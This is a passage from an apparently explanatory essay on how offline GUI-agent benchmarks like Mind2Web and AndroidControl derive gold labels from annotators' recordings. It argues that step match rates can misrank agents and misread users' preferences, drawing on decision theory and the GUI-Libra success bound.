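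Step match rates can flatter an agent because the replay repairs its mistakes. Suppose a second agent attempts the same six-step task. It shares all of the recorded person's preferences, but at each step it has a 10% chance of making a mistake that it can't undo. Offline, each mistake costs it one step, so it matches 90% of steps on average. In a live run it has to get through all six without a mistake, and its chance of doing so is

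$$0.9^6 \approx 53\%$$

The agent that fails nearly half the time therefore beats the faultless agent by 15 points on step match rate. It also has a higher complete match rate, at 53% against 12.5%. Both complete match rates are valid lower bounds on task success, but ranking the agents by them gives the wrong order.

Real mistakes may compound faster than this, because an early error can take the agent to screens unlike any in its training data. Zheng and colleagues found that live success fell for all four agents as the recorded path got longer. The gap between SeeAct's own grounding and human grounding also widened on longer tasks, which they attribute to grounding errors carrying over into later steps. An agent that can notice and correct its errors would be less affected.

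## Habits, tools and mistakes of the people who were recorded

Every gold label in these benchmarks started as an action chosen by a paid annotator, who followed instructions and used recording software. Researchers then edited the results. Any of these stages can add something to the label that the task didn't require, and annotators also make mistakes.

A habit is a valid action that reflects one person's way of working, such as sorting flights by price when a price filter would work as well. A convention is a rule imposed by the software, the instructions or later processing, such as logging typed text without a click before it. An error is an invalid action, such as tapping 13 June when the user asked for 12 June.

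*GUI-Libra* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to train agents on recorded sessions, uses $\mathcal{A}^*(s)$ for the set of valid actions in situation $s$ and $\tilde a(s)$ for the recorded action. A habit can arise only where the recorded action is valid and at least one other action is too. The recorded action is an error if it lies outside the set. A convention can influence which valid action the annotator picks, and it also limits which actions the record can contain.

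Yang and colleagues assume in their scoring that the recorded action is always valid. If so, an agent that matches it acted correctly, but an agent that does something else may have been right or wrong. If the recorded action was a mistake, the agent gets credit for repeating it.

### The annotators

Mind2Web's annotators came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Deng and colleagues accepted only workers with at least 1,000 approved jobs and an approval rate above 98%. Applicants also had to study a training document and a video, answer a questionnaire and record test demonstrations. Workers with that much experience have probably used many web forms, and Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their annotators may be more proficient on the web than other people.

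Workers received $0.80 for each approved task, or an estimated $10.10 an hour, which works out to a little under five minutes per task. Paying by the task gives people a reason to take the quickest route they know, although it is unclear how much this affected the recordings.

AndroidControl's 15,283 recordings came from only 20 annotators, each of whom trained for several weeks. Each annotator made about 760 recordings on average, so one person's preference for menus over search boxes could shape hundreds of labels. The harder test sets hold out apps, tasks or categories of app, but not annotators, so the same person's habits may appear in both the training and test data.

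To get a wider range of tasks, Li and colleagues asked the annotators to play 20 invented characters during the last four months of collection. A language model wrote the characters' occupations, hobbies and weekend plans. An annotator playing a retired teacher may well think of different errands, but there is little reason to expect them to operate the phone as a retired teacher would.

### Rehearsals and instructions

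Mind2Web's workers practised each task before they recorded it. They explored the website, closed pop-ups, went back to the homepage and reset anything they had changed.

The labels therefore show what someone does after learning how to do the task. Suppose a worker needs to find a shop's refund times and opens two wrong menus while practicing, a few minutes before the recording begins. The recording shows them going straight to Help. The benchmark then marks an agent wrong if it opens one of those menus on its first visit to the site, even though the worker did the same in practice.

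Annotators who recorded phone tasks had similar instructions. Rawles and colleagues asked raters to use the device naturally, as if a friend had asked them to do the task, but also to avoid unrelated clicks and unnecessary scrolling. Li and colleagues likewise told annotators to leave out unnecessary actions. Someone booking a flight for themselves might scroll through the results to compare departure times. An annotator following these instructions probably won't, and an agent that does scroll will have that step marked wrong.

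Android in the Wild also starts every multi-step task from a random screen, so raters have to show how to reach the right app. Many recordings must therefore begin with the rater leaving an unrelated screen. In one worked example from Rawles and colleagues' prompt for a language model, the task is to find the time in Berlin, but the phone shows a search for hotels in Mexico City. The example's answer is to tap the icon that clears the search bar, though going to the home screen and starting again would probably work too.

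Some labels depend on the test equipment. Raters marked a task as impossible if the emulated phone couldn't do it. Rawles and colleagues give the example of turning on the flashlight, which is impossible on the emulator but possible on nearly any real phone.

### From the annotator's hand to the label

| Dataset | Controls | Typing in the original record | Source of the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
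| Mind2Web | Browser and a separate dialogue window | One Type action | The worker, with later edits by the researchers |
| Android in the Wild, multi-step tasks | Emulated phone, mouse and keyboard | Text from a separate input field | Researchers, raters, help pages or a language model |
| AndroidControl | Real phone, operated through a web page | Click, then text entry | The annotator |

The raters who made the Android in the Wild recordings used a mouse and keyboard at a desktop computer instead of a touchscreen, and the software logged their clicks as taps. Rawles and colleagues note that this may produce somewhat different patterns from ordinary phone use. Raters also had to enter text in a separate field instead of using the on-screen keyboard.

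The raters had dedicated buttons for Home, Back and Enter, and Rawles and colleagues encouraged them to use these when necessary. A convenient Back button probably makes people less likely to tap an app's own back arrow. The matching rule treats the two as different actions, so the layout of the recording tool can lower a competent agent's score.

AndroidControl's annotators controlled a real phone through a web page that offered eight types of action. One of them, `open_app`, launches an app by name, whereas someone holding the phone would have to go to the home screen and find the icon. Li and colleagues partly allow for this by accepting a tap on an element whose text matches the app's name, but an agent that first goes to the home screen to look for the icon gets no credit for that step. They also accept a tap on an on-screen Back button in place of the phone's own.

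In Mind2Web, clicking a text field before typing counts as wrong, probably because of the tool used to record the workers. To record a step, a worker clicked an element in the browser. The tool highlighted the element, blocked the click and listed operations in a separate window. If the worker chose Type, the tool prompted for the text, entered it on the page and recorded only the typing, even though the worker had clicked the field first.

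ScribeAgent was trained on recordings from a tool that logs clicks and keystrokes as separate actions, so it clicks on a text field before typing in it. Shen and colleagues report that this doesn't match Mind2Web's recorded actions, but they don't trace the mismatch to how Mind2Web's recording tool works.

Shen and colleagues' revised scoring gives a rough idea of how much ScribeAgent's scores were lowered by clicking on text fields where the answer key had Type actions. They describe converting those clicks into Type actions before the comparison, and they also accepted more elements as correct. In one of their two set-ups, the larger model's complete match rate rose from 0 on all three Mind2Web test sets to between 5.7% and 11.8%. Several changes contributed to that rise. The score for operations is easier to interpret because it doesn't depend on which element the agent chose. It rose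 by 9 to 17 percentage points, and the converted clicks probably account for most of this.

The same AndroidControl recording can have two answer keys. The original data contains a click followed by text entry, but for efficiency Li and colleagues merge the two into one action before training or testing an agent. An agent that follows one version would lose marks under the other.

When processing the recordings, Li and colleagues also added labels that no annotator produced. Annotators tagged each recording as successful, infeasible or failed, but the recorded actions had no final step for an agent to predict, so Li and colleagues inserted one at the end of every recording. Since there are about five steps per task after processing, the inserted steps make up roughly a fifth of the total.

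The researchers removed other steps. The training set shrank from 74,722 steps to 70,796, even though they had added an end step to each of its 13,604 recordings. Merging and discarding must therefore have removed nearly a quarter of the original steps, about 17,500. The discarded steps included taps that matched no known element, either because the annotator had touched an empty area or because the phone's list of elements was incomplete.

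### Fitting the question to the answer

Mind2Web's workers proposed their own tasks, with suggestions from ChatGPT for inspiration, and then demonstrated the ones that Deng and colleagues approved. Workers could revise a task's description after recording it. The researchers then checked every recording and, where necessary, changed the description to cover all the recorded actions.

They discarded 61 of 2,411 tasks. They reworded the descriptions of 390 of the remaining 2,350 tasks, or about one in six, and removed extra steps from 187 recordings, or 8%.

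Suppose a worker proposes "Find a one-way flight from Boston to Chicago on 12 June" but also ticks "Nonstop" while recording. The reviewer can delete that step or add "nonstop" to the task description. Adding the word turns the worker's habit into a requirement, which makes the label fairer because an agent that ignores the filter has now missed part of the request.

The drawback is that the instruction becomes partly a summary of one session. A real user might not have mentioned nonstop flights, or might not have cared about them, but the revised description presents them as something the user asked for.

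Rewording can also hide mistakes. If the worker picks 13 June, a reviewer can change the date in the description to match, and the recording becomes a correct answer to a slightly different task. The scoring is then sound, but the dataset no longer shows the worker's mistake. Deng and colleagues don't break down the 390 changes by cause, so that number can't be used as an error rate.

Rewording the task description also cannot make every recorded step necessary. To require entering the destination before the date, as the worker did, a description would have to spell out the steps, which Mind2Web deliberately avoids.

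The researchers also standardised where recordings begin and end. If the task was to find an item, the recording could stop at the search results without opening a product page. They removed steps such as closing advertisements, and the workers had already dealt with pop-ups and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to block automated visitors. These choices make the labels more consistent, but a high score doesn't show that an agent can handle such interruptions, which Deng and colleagues call a significant part of the real web.

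For one set of tasks in Android in the Wild, raters wrote the instructions after the actions had been recorded. They watched the recordings, picked out stretches of about two to five screens and wrote an instruction for each, such as "add item to cart". Rawles and colleagues call this hindsight relabelling, and it produced 26,303 recordings.

Their best agent matched 80.3% of steps in this set on the standard test, compared with 63.7% to 77.5% in the four sets of longer tasks. An instruction written to fit a recording leaves fewer choices open, which may explain part of the difference. The stretches are also short, so they probably need less planning.

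AndroidControl's instructions for each step also narrow the agent's choices. On apps outside its training data, Li and colleagues' best-trained model matched 58.5% of steps with the goal alone and 78.5% with the step instructions. The 20-point gain combines two effects, because the step instructions supply some of the planning and also indicate which of several valid actions the annotator was about to choose.

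### Errors that remain

AndroidControl deliberately keeps spelling and grammar mistakes in its instructions. Li and colleagues left them in because people often make such mistakes. They make the test more realistic and don't in themselves make the recorded actions wrong. However, if the annotator typed the corrected word and the agent copied the misspelling, the agent could be marked wrong.

Wrong actions are more serious. If 5% of a benchmark's labels were errors, spread independently across its steps, a faultless agent could match at most 95% of steps. Its chance of matching every step of a seven-step task would be at most about 70%.

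The real error rate is hard to establish. Mind2Web's counts include only the problems that reviewers found and fixed, not those they missed. For Android in the Wild, Rawles and colleagues inspected only a subset of the multi-step recordings by hand.

Yang and colleagues describe recorded sessions as inevitably noisy, with some wrong action types and inaccurate click positions. They combined several public collections, including AndroidControl, Android in the Wild and a version of Mind2Web with screenshots. An initial clean-up left about 170,000 steps, and two automatic checks reduced these to 81,000 for training.

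In the first check, a model predicted the action ten times, and Yang and colleagues dropped the step if fewer than 30% of the predictions matched the label. In the second, a larger model received a description of the target and drew a box around it on the screenshot. They kept the step only if the recorded click fell inside the box.

The checks removed more than half the steps, but it would be a mistake to conclude that more than half the labels were wrong. The first check can't distinguish an error from a habit that the model doesn't share. Suppose the recorded action is valid, but the model would choose it only 20% of the time. The step survives if at least three of the ten predictions match, which has a probability of

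$$P(X \ge 3) = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{2}\binom{10}{k}(0.2)^k(0.8)^{10-k} \approx 0.32$$

The check would therefore discard this correct label about two times in three. It would also keep a wrong label if the model tended to make the same mistake. The second check has a similar weakness, because a language model wrote the target descriptions and could have misidentified the target.

This filtering may still produce better training data, since a model can learn from a smaller set of clear examples. Using it to correct an answer key is riskier, because it favours labels that match the checking model's own answers.

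### Would another person have done the same?

The most direct way to identify habits would be to have many people do the same task from the same screen and count how often they choose the same action. Mind2Web has only one recording per task, so it can't be used for this. Android in the Wild has many recordings of each instruction for Google's apps, but they start from random screens, and Rawles and colleagues don't report how often raters agreed.

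A small calculation shows why such a figure would help. Let $q_i$ be the share of people who choose valid action $i$ on a given screen. If the benchmark uses one randomly chosen person's recording, then

$$\text{chance that a second person matches} = \sum_i q_i^2, \qquad \text{best possible chance for an agent} = \max_i q_i$$

If 70% of people sort the flights and 30% filter them, a second person matches the recording $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 58\%$ of the time. An agent that always sorts matches it 70% of the time, so it scores 12 points higher than the average person on this step without being any better at finding flights.

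Android in the Wild offers indirect evidence of how predictable people are. On the standard test for Google's apps, Rawles and colleagues' best agent had trained on an average of roughly 1,600 other recordings of each instruction. It still failed to match 24.3% of steps, even under a rule that accepts fairly inaccurate taps. Some of those misses must be the agent's mistakes, and the random starting screens make prediction harder. The figure therefore doesn't measure disagreement between raters, though it is consistent with a fair amount of it.

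Older users could differ from the people in these datasets in ways that affect the score. Suppose 30% of people over 70 sorted the flights and 70% used the filter. The agent that always sorts would then match only 30% of their recordings on this step, although sorting would be just as valid as before. These percentages are invented, and the published data is of little use for estimating the real ones. Deng and colleagues suggest that future datasets include people of different ages and people who have difficulty using websites. Rawles and colleagues withhold further details about their raters for privacy reasons, so outside researchers can't compare the existing recordings by age.

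## What a recorded choice shows about what a user wants

Counting how many people sort flights by price and how many filter them would show which habit is more common, but not whether any of them cared. Someone who sorts may dislike filters or may simply have overlooked the filter button. Treating the step match rate as a measure of how well an agent serves its user therefore requires an argument, roughly like this:

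1. The person did A.
2. People do what they prefer among the options they see.
3. So the person preferred A.
4. An agent serving a user should do what such a person prefers.

If all of this holds, the agent should do A, and a mark of 0 for anything else is fair.

"The person did A" is the safest of these claims, although recording tools and later processing altered some actions and added others. The larger problems are inferring what the person preferred from what they did, and assuming that the user has the same preference.

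### Picking between equals

In 1977 the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser published "Picking and Choosing", an essay on decisions in which nothing favours one option over another. By their definition, which Sunstein quotes in *Picking vs. Choosing*, people choose when a difference in their preferences determines what they take, and pick when their preferences are symmetrical.

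Ullmann-Margalit's later essay *Opting* gives the example of a bowl of candies that look identical to you. You may take only one, and you would rather have one than none. Taking a candy shows that you wanted one, but not that you preferred it to the others. An annotator who taps a "Cheapest" tab instead of a "Sort by price" button is often in the same position. The tap shows that they wanted to see the cheap flights first, but not that they cared which control they used.

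Picking is more common than the candy bowl example suggests. In his review of *Normal Rationality*, a collection of Ullmann-Margalit's essays, Pettigrew explains that the options needn't be identical, as long as their differences don't matter to the person or the person doesn't know about them. An app's back arrow and the phone's back button look different and are in different places, but few people have a reason to care which one they press.

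People who are indifferent between options often settle on a rule, such as always taking the left-hand can of soup from the shelf. An observer who watched a hundred shopping trips would see perfect consistency and might infer a strong preference for left-hand cans, even though the shopper adopted the rule because they were indifferent. As Pettigrew recounts, Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser use this example in a footnote against the theory that choices reveal preferences. If people picked at random, many recordings of one screen would show a spread of actions, but an annotator's tie-breaking rule could produce hundreds of consistent labels without expressing a preference.

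A habit can also be worse than the alternatives by the person's own standards. In their 1987 work on the "active user", Carroll and Rosson argued that people keep to familiar methods even when better ones exist. Someone who has always sorted flights might prefer filtering them if they tried it.

An indifferent user and an undecided user can make the same recorded choice. Suppose a traveller can take a nonstop flight for $180 or a one-stop flight for $150. An indifferent traveller would be equally happy with either, while an undecided one cares about both time and money but hasn't settled how much an hour is worth. Gerasimou (2021) notes that it is unclear how choice data could distinguish the two when people may be undecided as well as indifferent. Cutting the nonstop fare by $1 should lead the indifferent traveller to choose it and might not sway the undecided one, but a recording includes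 only the original fares.

If the user is indifferent, an agent can toss a coin. *Randomization vs. Selection* argues that if the user is undecided, repeated coin tosses can lose money. Suppose the traveller holds the $180 nonstop ticket, can't decide between it and the $150 flight, and swaps them on a coin toss. The nonstop fare then rises to $190. The traveller is still undecided, tosses again and swaps back, and has paid $10 extra for the original flight. The paper argues that deliberately selecting one option avoids such losses. This is a reason for an agent to be consistent in its own choices, but not to match the annotator's.

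Stone (2011) concludes in *The Concept of Picking* that picking and choosing need different kinds of justification. A choice needs a reason for taking one option over the others, while a pick should need only that the option was acceptable and that the person had to take one. If an annotator picked one of two acceptable buttons, an agent that taps the other has the same justification.

### Defining preference by choice

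One way to defend inferring preferences from actions is to define preferences in terms of choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Paul Samuelson proposed doing this in 1938 and dropping all reference to mental states. His proposal was influential, but economists have largely not gone that far.

*Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* describes revealed preference theory, which starts from choices and treats a preference ordering as a formal way of representing them. Consistency is then a property of the choices, whatever the motive. A common consistency requirement is that someone who takes $x$ when $y$ is available should not take $y$ on another occasion when $x$ is available.

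People can break this rule just by being polite. In an example from the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen, a guest leaves the last apple in the bowl but takes an apple if there are two. The guest has then chosen nothing over the apple in one case and the apple over nothing in the other. The guest isn't confused, because taking the last apple is a different act from taking one of two, but a bare list of choices leaves out that difference.

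Sen had discussed the subject in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973). According to *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality*, he objected that talk of "revealing" a preference presupposes something in the mind for the behaviour to reveal. We then need evidence to tell whether a given action expresses that inner state or serves some hidden strategic purpose.

The objection is a problem for the argument for gold labels, because that argument fails if "prefer" keeps the same meaning throughout. If "the person preferred sorting" means only that they sorted when they could have filtered, then people do what they prefer by definition. But then telling an agent to do what the person prefers just means telling it to do what the person did, which is the conclusion the argument was supposed to support.

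The other option is to treat preferences as real states of mind. Dietrich and List (2012) defend this view in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* and compare preferences to electrons, which scientists also can't observe directly. An agent has an obvious reason to respect preferences in this sense, but a tap is then only evidence of a preference, and possibly weak evidence.

Sen made a broader version of this complaint in "Rational Fools" (1977). He wrote that economists give a person one preference ordering and expect it to reflect their interests, their welfare, their idea of what should be done and their actual behaviour. "Can one preference ordering do all these things?" he asks in the passage reproduced in *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006). Readers of a benchmark expect nearly as much of a gold label when they treat a log of what an annotator did as a guide to what would have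 been good for a user. Even an accurate report of the annotator's preferences might not show what would have been good for the user. Hausman argues in *Revealed-Preference Theory* (2012) that one can't sensibly define preferences as expected benefit to oneself.

Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, argues that critics have shown only that the theory must refer to mental states in a limited way, when describing the options a person faces. This may well answer the critics in economics, but benchmark recordings lack the information needed to describe those options. A screenshot shows every control on the screen but not which ones the person noticed. An annotator who sorted a list without seeing the filter button did not choose sorting over filtering.

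### When a mistake looks like a preference

A person who taps 13 June when booking a flight may want to fly on the 13th, or may have meant to tap the 12th. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) studied how far behaviour can settle such questions.

They describe a person by two things that nobody can observe directly. The reward function $R$ gives the value of each action in each situation, and the planner $p$ turns those values into behaviour, including all the person's biases and slips. The observable part is the policy $\pi$, which gives the action the person takes in each situation. An explanation fits the behaviour if

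$$p(R) = \pi$$

For any policy $\pi$ and any reward function, some planner makes this equation true, because a planner can ignore the reward function and produce $\pi$ regardless. So the tap on 13 June could come from a competent person who wants the 13th, a clumsy person who wants the 12th, or someone with no wishes who happens to act this way.

One of the explanations that Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate pairs a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward with this reward function:

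$$R_\pi(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \pi(s) = a \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

On the recorded screens, this formula is the same as an exact step match. Treating the step match rate as a measure of how well an agent serves the user therefore assumes that the user wanted only to perform those particular actions. Looser matching rules count more taps as correct but keep the same assumption.

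More recordings wouldn't solve the problem on their own, because the proof already assumes the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve it either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and the degenerate explanations are among the shortest. A sensible explanation is also about as long as one in which the person has the opposite wishes and always acts against them. These results assume a reasonable choice of programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, based on qualitative arguments, that a realistic account of human biases is longer than the degenerate explanations.

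Benchmarks are in a better position than this suggests because they come with written instructions. If the instruction gives the date as 12 June, the tap on 13 June was a mistake. We can conclude this only by assuming that people generally mean what they write, which we couldn't establish from any number of recorded taps. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions like this normative, and think that people share many of them when they judge one another's behaviour. But an instruction that gives the date usually doesn't mention sorting or filtering, so it doesn't help with the steps where several actions are valid.

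A common way of inferring preferences assumes that people are "noisily rational", meaning that they take better options more often. The probability of an action then rises exponentially with its value $u$:

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{u(a)}}{\sum_b e^{u(b)}}$$

If 70% of people sort and 30% filter, this gives

$$u(\text{sort}) - u(\text{filter}) = \ln\frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx 0.85$$

The method implies that people value sorting more than filtering. But if most of them learned to sort on an older website and never tried the filter, they could value the two equally or even prefer the filter. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that repeated mistakes bias the method's results, because it treats errors as random.

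### Preferences formed on the screen

All of this assumes that the person had a preference before seeing the screen, which may not always be true. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. If an irrelevant number can do that, a crossed-out fare on a travel site might change what a person considers cheap.

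Thoma (2021), in *On the possibility of an anti-paternalist behavioural welfare economics*, draws from behavioural economics the lesson that people's choices don't always show stable preferences independent of context. One response is to look for the latent preference a person would have shown without bias. Thoma discusses the economist Robert Sugden's objection that this idea relies on a doubtful assumption that each person has a rational agent hidden inside them.

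If Sugden is right, removing mistakes from an answer key won't always uncover what the annotator wanted. That seems especially likely for the small steps of operating an interface. A traveller probably has a view about leaving at 5:30 in the morning, but is unlikely to have a standing view about tabs and drop-down menus.

### The annotator and the user are different people

Suppose the annotator did prefer sorting, and knew about the filter. It still isn't clear why an agent working for somebody else should sort.

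An annotator who records a flight booking is paid if the recording is approved. That gives them a reason to reach the stated goal, so the steps the goal requires are fairly informative about what a user wants. They have much less reason to care about anything the goal leaves out, because, unlike a real traveller, they won't have to take the flight.

Users who hand a task to an agent may care a good deal about side effects and about what the agent does without permission, but many won't care which button it used to sort a list.

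An agent also has different abilities from a person, so the best route for one may be a poor route for the other. If a phone shows 60 unsorted flights six at a time, a person looking for the cheapest would have to scroll nine times and remember the lowest fare so far. A person would sensibly sort by price instead, which takes two taps. An agent that reads the page's code may receive all 60 prices at once, which would make the two taps unnecessary. An agent that works from screenshots is in roughly the same position as the person and should probably sort too.

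| | Without sorting | With sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Person, six flights visible | 9 scrolls | 2 taps |
| Agent using screenshots | 9 scrolls | 2 taps |
| Agent reading all 60 prices in the code | No actions | 2 taps |

All three want the cheapest flight. The code-reading agent would have to take two unnecessary actions to match the recording. Armstrong and Mindermann give a similar reason why researchers often try to learn a person's goals instead of copying their actions. Copying is less suitable when an agent has to outperform people or work in new surroundings.

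### What a demonstration does establish

A correctly completed demonstration proves that the task was possible on that version of the site on the day of the recording. An agent that declares the same task impossible on the same screens is therefore wrong. The demonstration also shows how many actions are enough. If someone finished in seven, the task needs at most seven, and an agent that uses 40 could have taken a shorter route.

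Demonstrations may also carry norms that nobody wrote down. A person booking a flight may leave the newsletter box unticked and decline the travel insurance, though the instruction mentions neither and they might struggle to list such things if asked. *The Act of Choice* argues that even people who can't judge what is best often draw on abilities when they choose, which makes choosing different from picking at random. An experienced traveller who passes over a suspiciously cheap fare may be using such an ability. The best reason for taking recorded behaviour seriously seems to be that an agent trained on many recordings of such choices could pick up some of this caution, which a written specification might leave out.

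The difficulty is telling a norm from a quirk, and a single recording is weak evidence. Suppose it is equally likely, before anyone looks, that people generally avoid sponsored results, in which case 90% skip them, or that they have no view, in which case half do. One recording of a person skipping them raises the probability of a general norm from 50% to

$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.5} \approx 64\%$$

If ten people working independently all skip the sponsored results, the probability rises to

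$$\frac{0.9^{10}}{0.9^{10} + 0.5^{10}} \approx 99.7\%$$

Annotators who learned from the same training material aren't fully independent, so the real figure would be lower. The ten recordings support the claim that people share the practice. They might share it for a good reason, or because older adverts led them to form a habit that no longer helps.

### Sorting by price and skipping the adverts

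Suppose a person is given the instruction "Find the cheapest one-way flight from Boston to Chicago on 12 June". They enter the details, tap "Sort by price", scroll past two sponsored results above the sorted list, and open the first ordinary result, which costs $180.

| Recorded action | What one can infer | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Taps "Sort by price" | Sorting works on this site and helps with the task | Whether the person noticed the filter, or would have minded using it |
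| Scrolls past two sponsored results | A person can reach an ordinary fare without opening an advert | Whether they compared the fares, distrust adverts or skip them from habit |
| Opens the $180 flight | The person treated this flight as the answer | Whether the user would accept its departure time, airline or baggage fee |

Mind2Web doesn't record scrolling, so the middle row would be missing. The click on a lower result would be the only sign that the person had skipped anything.

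The stored screen shows the sponsored fares, so it can partly explain why the person skipped them. If they were $195 and $210, neither flight satisfied the instruction, and the choice needs no explanation involving adverts. If one of them was also $180, either $180 flight satisfied the instruction, and the person may have been following a norm or choosing arbitrarily. If one was $170, the person missed the cheapest flight and the gold label is wrong, unless they knew of a fee that the screen didn't show. In all three cases, the person's actions are the same and an agent that opens the sponsored result fails the step.

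A second session with different prices would help distinguish between some of these explanations. If the same person examined both fares and still skipped a sponsored flight at $170, they weren't choosing by listed price alone. Asking them would be quicker, though people's accounts of their own clicks aren't always reliable. Either way, the answer would describe only the annotator, so an agent that needs to know how its user feels about sponsored fares would have to ask the user.

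## When matching scores predict task success

People who compare agents usually want to know which one will finish more tasks, but an offline benchmark measures only which one matches more recorded steps. Very weak agents do badly on both measures, but competent agents can rank differently on the two, as in the earlier example where a faultless agent matched fewer steps than one that failed nearly half its live runs. In the GUI-Libra paper, Yang and colleagues derive a formula relating the two measures and report both for the same agents.

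### A lower limit on task success

Yang and colleagues call the mark for a step match a partially verifiable reward. It is a reward because they also use it to train models. With $\tilde a(s)$ again for the recorded action in situation $s$ and $\mathcal{A}^*(s)$ for the set of valid actions, a match proves that the agent's action $a$ was valid and a mismatch proves nothing:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = \mathbf{1}[a = \tilde a(s)], \qquad \tilde r = 1 \Rightarrow a \in \mathcal{A}^*(s), \qquad \tilde r = 0 \not\Rightarrow a \notin \mathcal{A}^*(s)$$

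An action is valid here if it correctly advances the task, so opening the wrong tab is invalid even if the agent could still go back. The formula uses five quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $M$ | Offline score: the agent's average chance of choosing the recorded action, over the recorded situations |
| $\eta$ | Its average chance of choosing a valid action that differs from the recorded one |
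| $C$ | State mismatch: the largest factor by which any situation is more common at some step of the agent's live runs than in the recordings |
| $H$ | Horizon: the largest number of steps in a run |
| $J$ | The agent's chance of completing the task in a live run |

The result is a lower limit on task success:

$$J \ge 1 - H \cdot C \cdot (1 - M - \eta)$$

It rests on three assumptions:

- Every recorded action is valid.
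- A run fails only if the agent takes at least one invalid action.
- The agent never reaches a situation that doesn't occur in the recordings.

The proof is short. In the recorded situations, the agent takes a valid action with average probability $M + \eta$, so it takes an invalid one with probability $1 - M - \eta$. In a live run, it may meet the situations it handles badly more often than they occur in the recordings, but at most $C$ times as often. Its chance of an invalid action at any one step is therefore at most $C(1 - M - \eta)$. The chance of at least one invalid action in a run can't be larger than the sum of the chances at each step, so

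$$1 - J \le \sum_{t=1}^{H} P(a_t \text{ is invalid}) \le H \cdot C \cdot (1 - M - \eta)$$

Suppose an agent matches 90% of steps on seven-step tasks, and $C$ is 1. If eight of the ten percentage points of mismatched steps are valid alternatives, the agent completes at least $1 - 7 \times 0.02 = 86\%$ of tasks. If all ten are mistakes, this lower bound falls to $1 - 7 \times 0.10 = 30\%$. The step match rate is 90% in both cases, and $\eta$ can't be determined from the recordings.

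The true success rate can be well above the limit. If mistakes occurred independently on 10% of steps, the rate would be 48%, as calculated earlier.

The limit becomes useless once $H \cdot C \cdot (1 - M - \eta)$ reaches 1, because a success rate can't be below zero. With seven steps and $C = 1$, this happens when one action in seven is invalid. Yang and colleagues allow 20 steps on AndroidWorld, so the limit is above zero only if fewer than 5% of actions are invalid. Their best model, GUI-Libra-8B, matched 64.3% of steps in an offline test based on AndroidControl. At least 86% of its mismatches would have to be valid for the limit to be above zero over 20 steps.

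A $C$ of 1 is also too low under the definition, which compares a single step of the live runs with the recordings as a whole and treats the history as part of the situation. If every task takes seven steps, first-step situations make up one-seventh of the recordings but all of the live first steps. $C$ is then at least 7, even for an agent that behaves exactly like the annotators, and the 86% limit drops to $1 - 7 \times 7 \times 0.02 = 2\%$. One fix is to define $C$ by comparing the recordings with whole live runs instead of single steps. The same proof still works, and $C$ can then be 1.

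The assumptions cause more trouble. Yang and colleagues estimate that about 20% of AndroidControl's labels have the wrong action type or position. If the agent copies an invalid recorded action on a share $w$ of steps, those mistakes count as matches in $M$, and the chance of an invalid action rises to $1 - M - \eta + w$. With $w = 0.02$, the 86% in the example falls to 72%.

A run can also fail without any invalid action if the agent takes a correct route that is longer than the step limit.

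The requirement that the agent stay within recorded situations is the hardest to meet. An agent that uses the search box where the annotator browsed through menus will probably land on a page that isn't in the recording. $C$ is then undefined and the formula doesn't apply, even though the search was valid. This would happen often with one recording per task, as in Mind2Web, so the formula is more useful for explaining why the two scores can differ than for calculating an agent's success rate.

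### A higher score for a worse agent

Even when all the assumptions hold, $M$ can rise without $J$ rising. Yang and colleagues give a counterexample with one decision and three possible actions. Applied to the flight task, suppose the annotator tapped the "Cheapest" tab, "Sort by price" would also have worked, and the only other option is to buy the first flight listed, which is too expensive.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
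|---|---|---|
| Taps "Cheapest" (recorded) | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Taps "Sort by price" (valid, no credit) | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Buys the first flight (invalid) | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| **Offline score $M$** | **0.2** | **0.4** |
| **Chance of a valid action, $M + \eta$** | **0.9** | **0.5** |

Agent B's match score is twice Agent A's, but Agent B buys the wrong flight half the time. It succeeds less often than Agent A only because its $\eta$ is 0.1, while Agent A's is 0.7. Drift and accumulated error don't affect the result, because both agents see the same screen and take only one step.

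Training on match scores could turn an agent like A into one like B. Yang and colleagues use reinforcement learning. The model tries eight actions for each recorded step and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a reward. Tapping "Sort by price" earns no more of the reward for choosing the right action than buying the wrong flight does, so the training discourages both.

To limit the damage, they add a penalty on drifting from the starting model, known as KL regularisation. The further the model's action probabilities move from those it had before reinforcement learning, the more it loses. They prove that this keeps both $C$ and $\eta$ within bounds. Let $\varepsilon$ be the most the model may drift in any situation, measured by KL divergence, and let $\rho$ be the share of the recordings taken up by the rarest situation. If $\delta$ is the starting model's average chance of not choosing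 the recorded action, then

$$C \le C_{\text{start}} + \frac{H\sqrt{2\varepsilon}}{\rho}, \qquad \eta \le \delta + \sqrt{\varepsilon/2}$$

The bound on $C$ is very loose. With seven steps, $\varepsilon = 0.02$ and 10,000 equally common situations, it allows $C$ to grow by $7 \times 0.2 / 0.0001 = 14{,}000$. The proof therefore shows the direction of the penalty's effect but gives no useful estimate of its size, so the case for the penalty has to rest on experiments.

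### Where the two scores rise together

Yang and colleagues compared the scores of checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during training. They tested checkpoints of a three-billion-parameter model and a seven-billion-parameter model offline on AndroidControl, where the models received only the goal, and online on AndroidWorld.

| Checkpoints | Pearson correlation | Rank correlation |
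|---|---|---|
| All | 0.76 | Not given in the text |
| With the drift penalty | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Without it | 0.63 | 0.53 |

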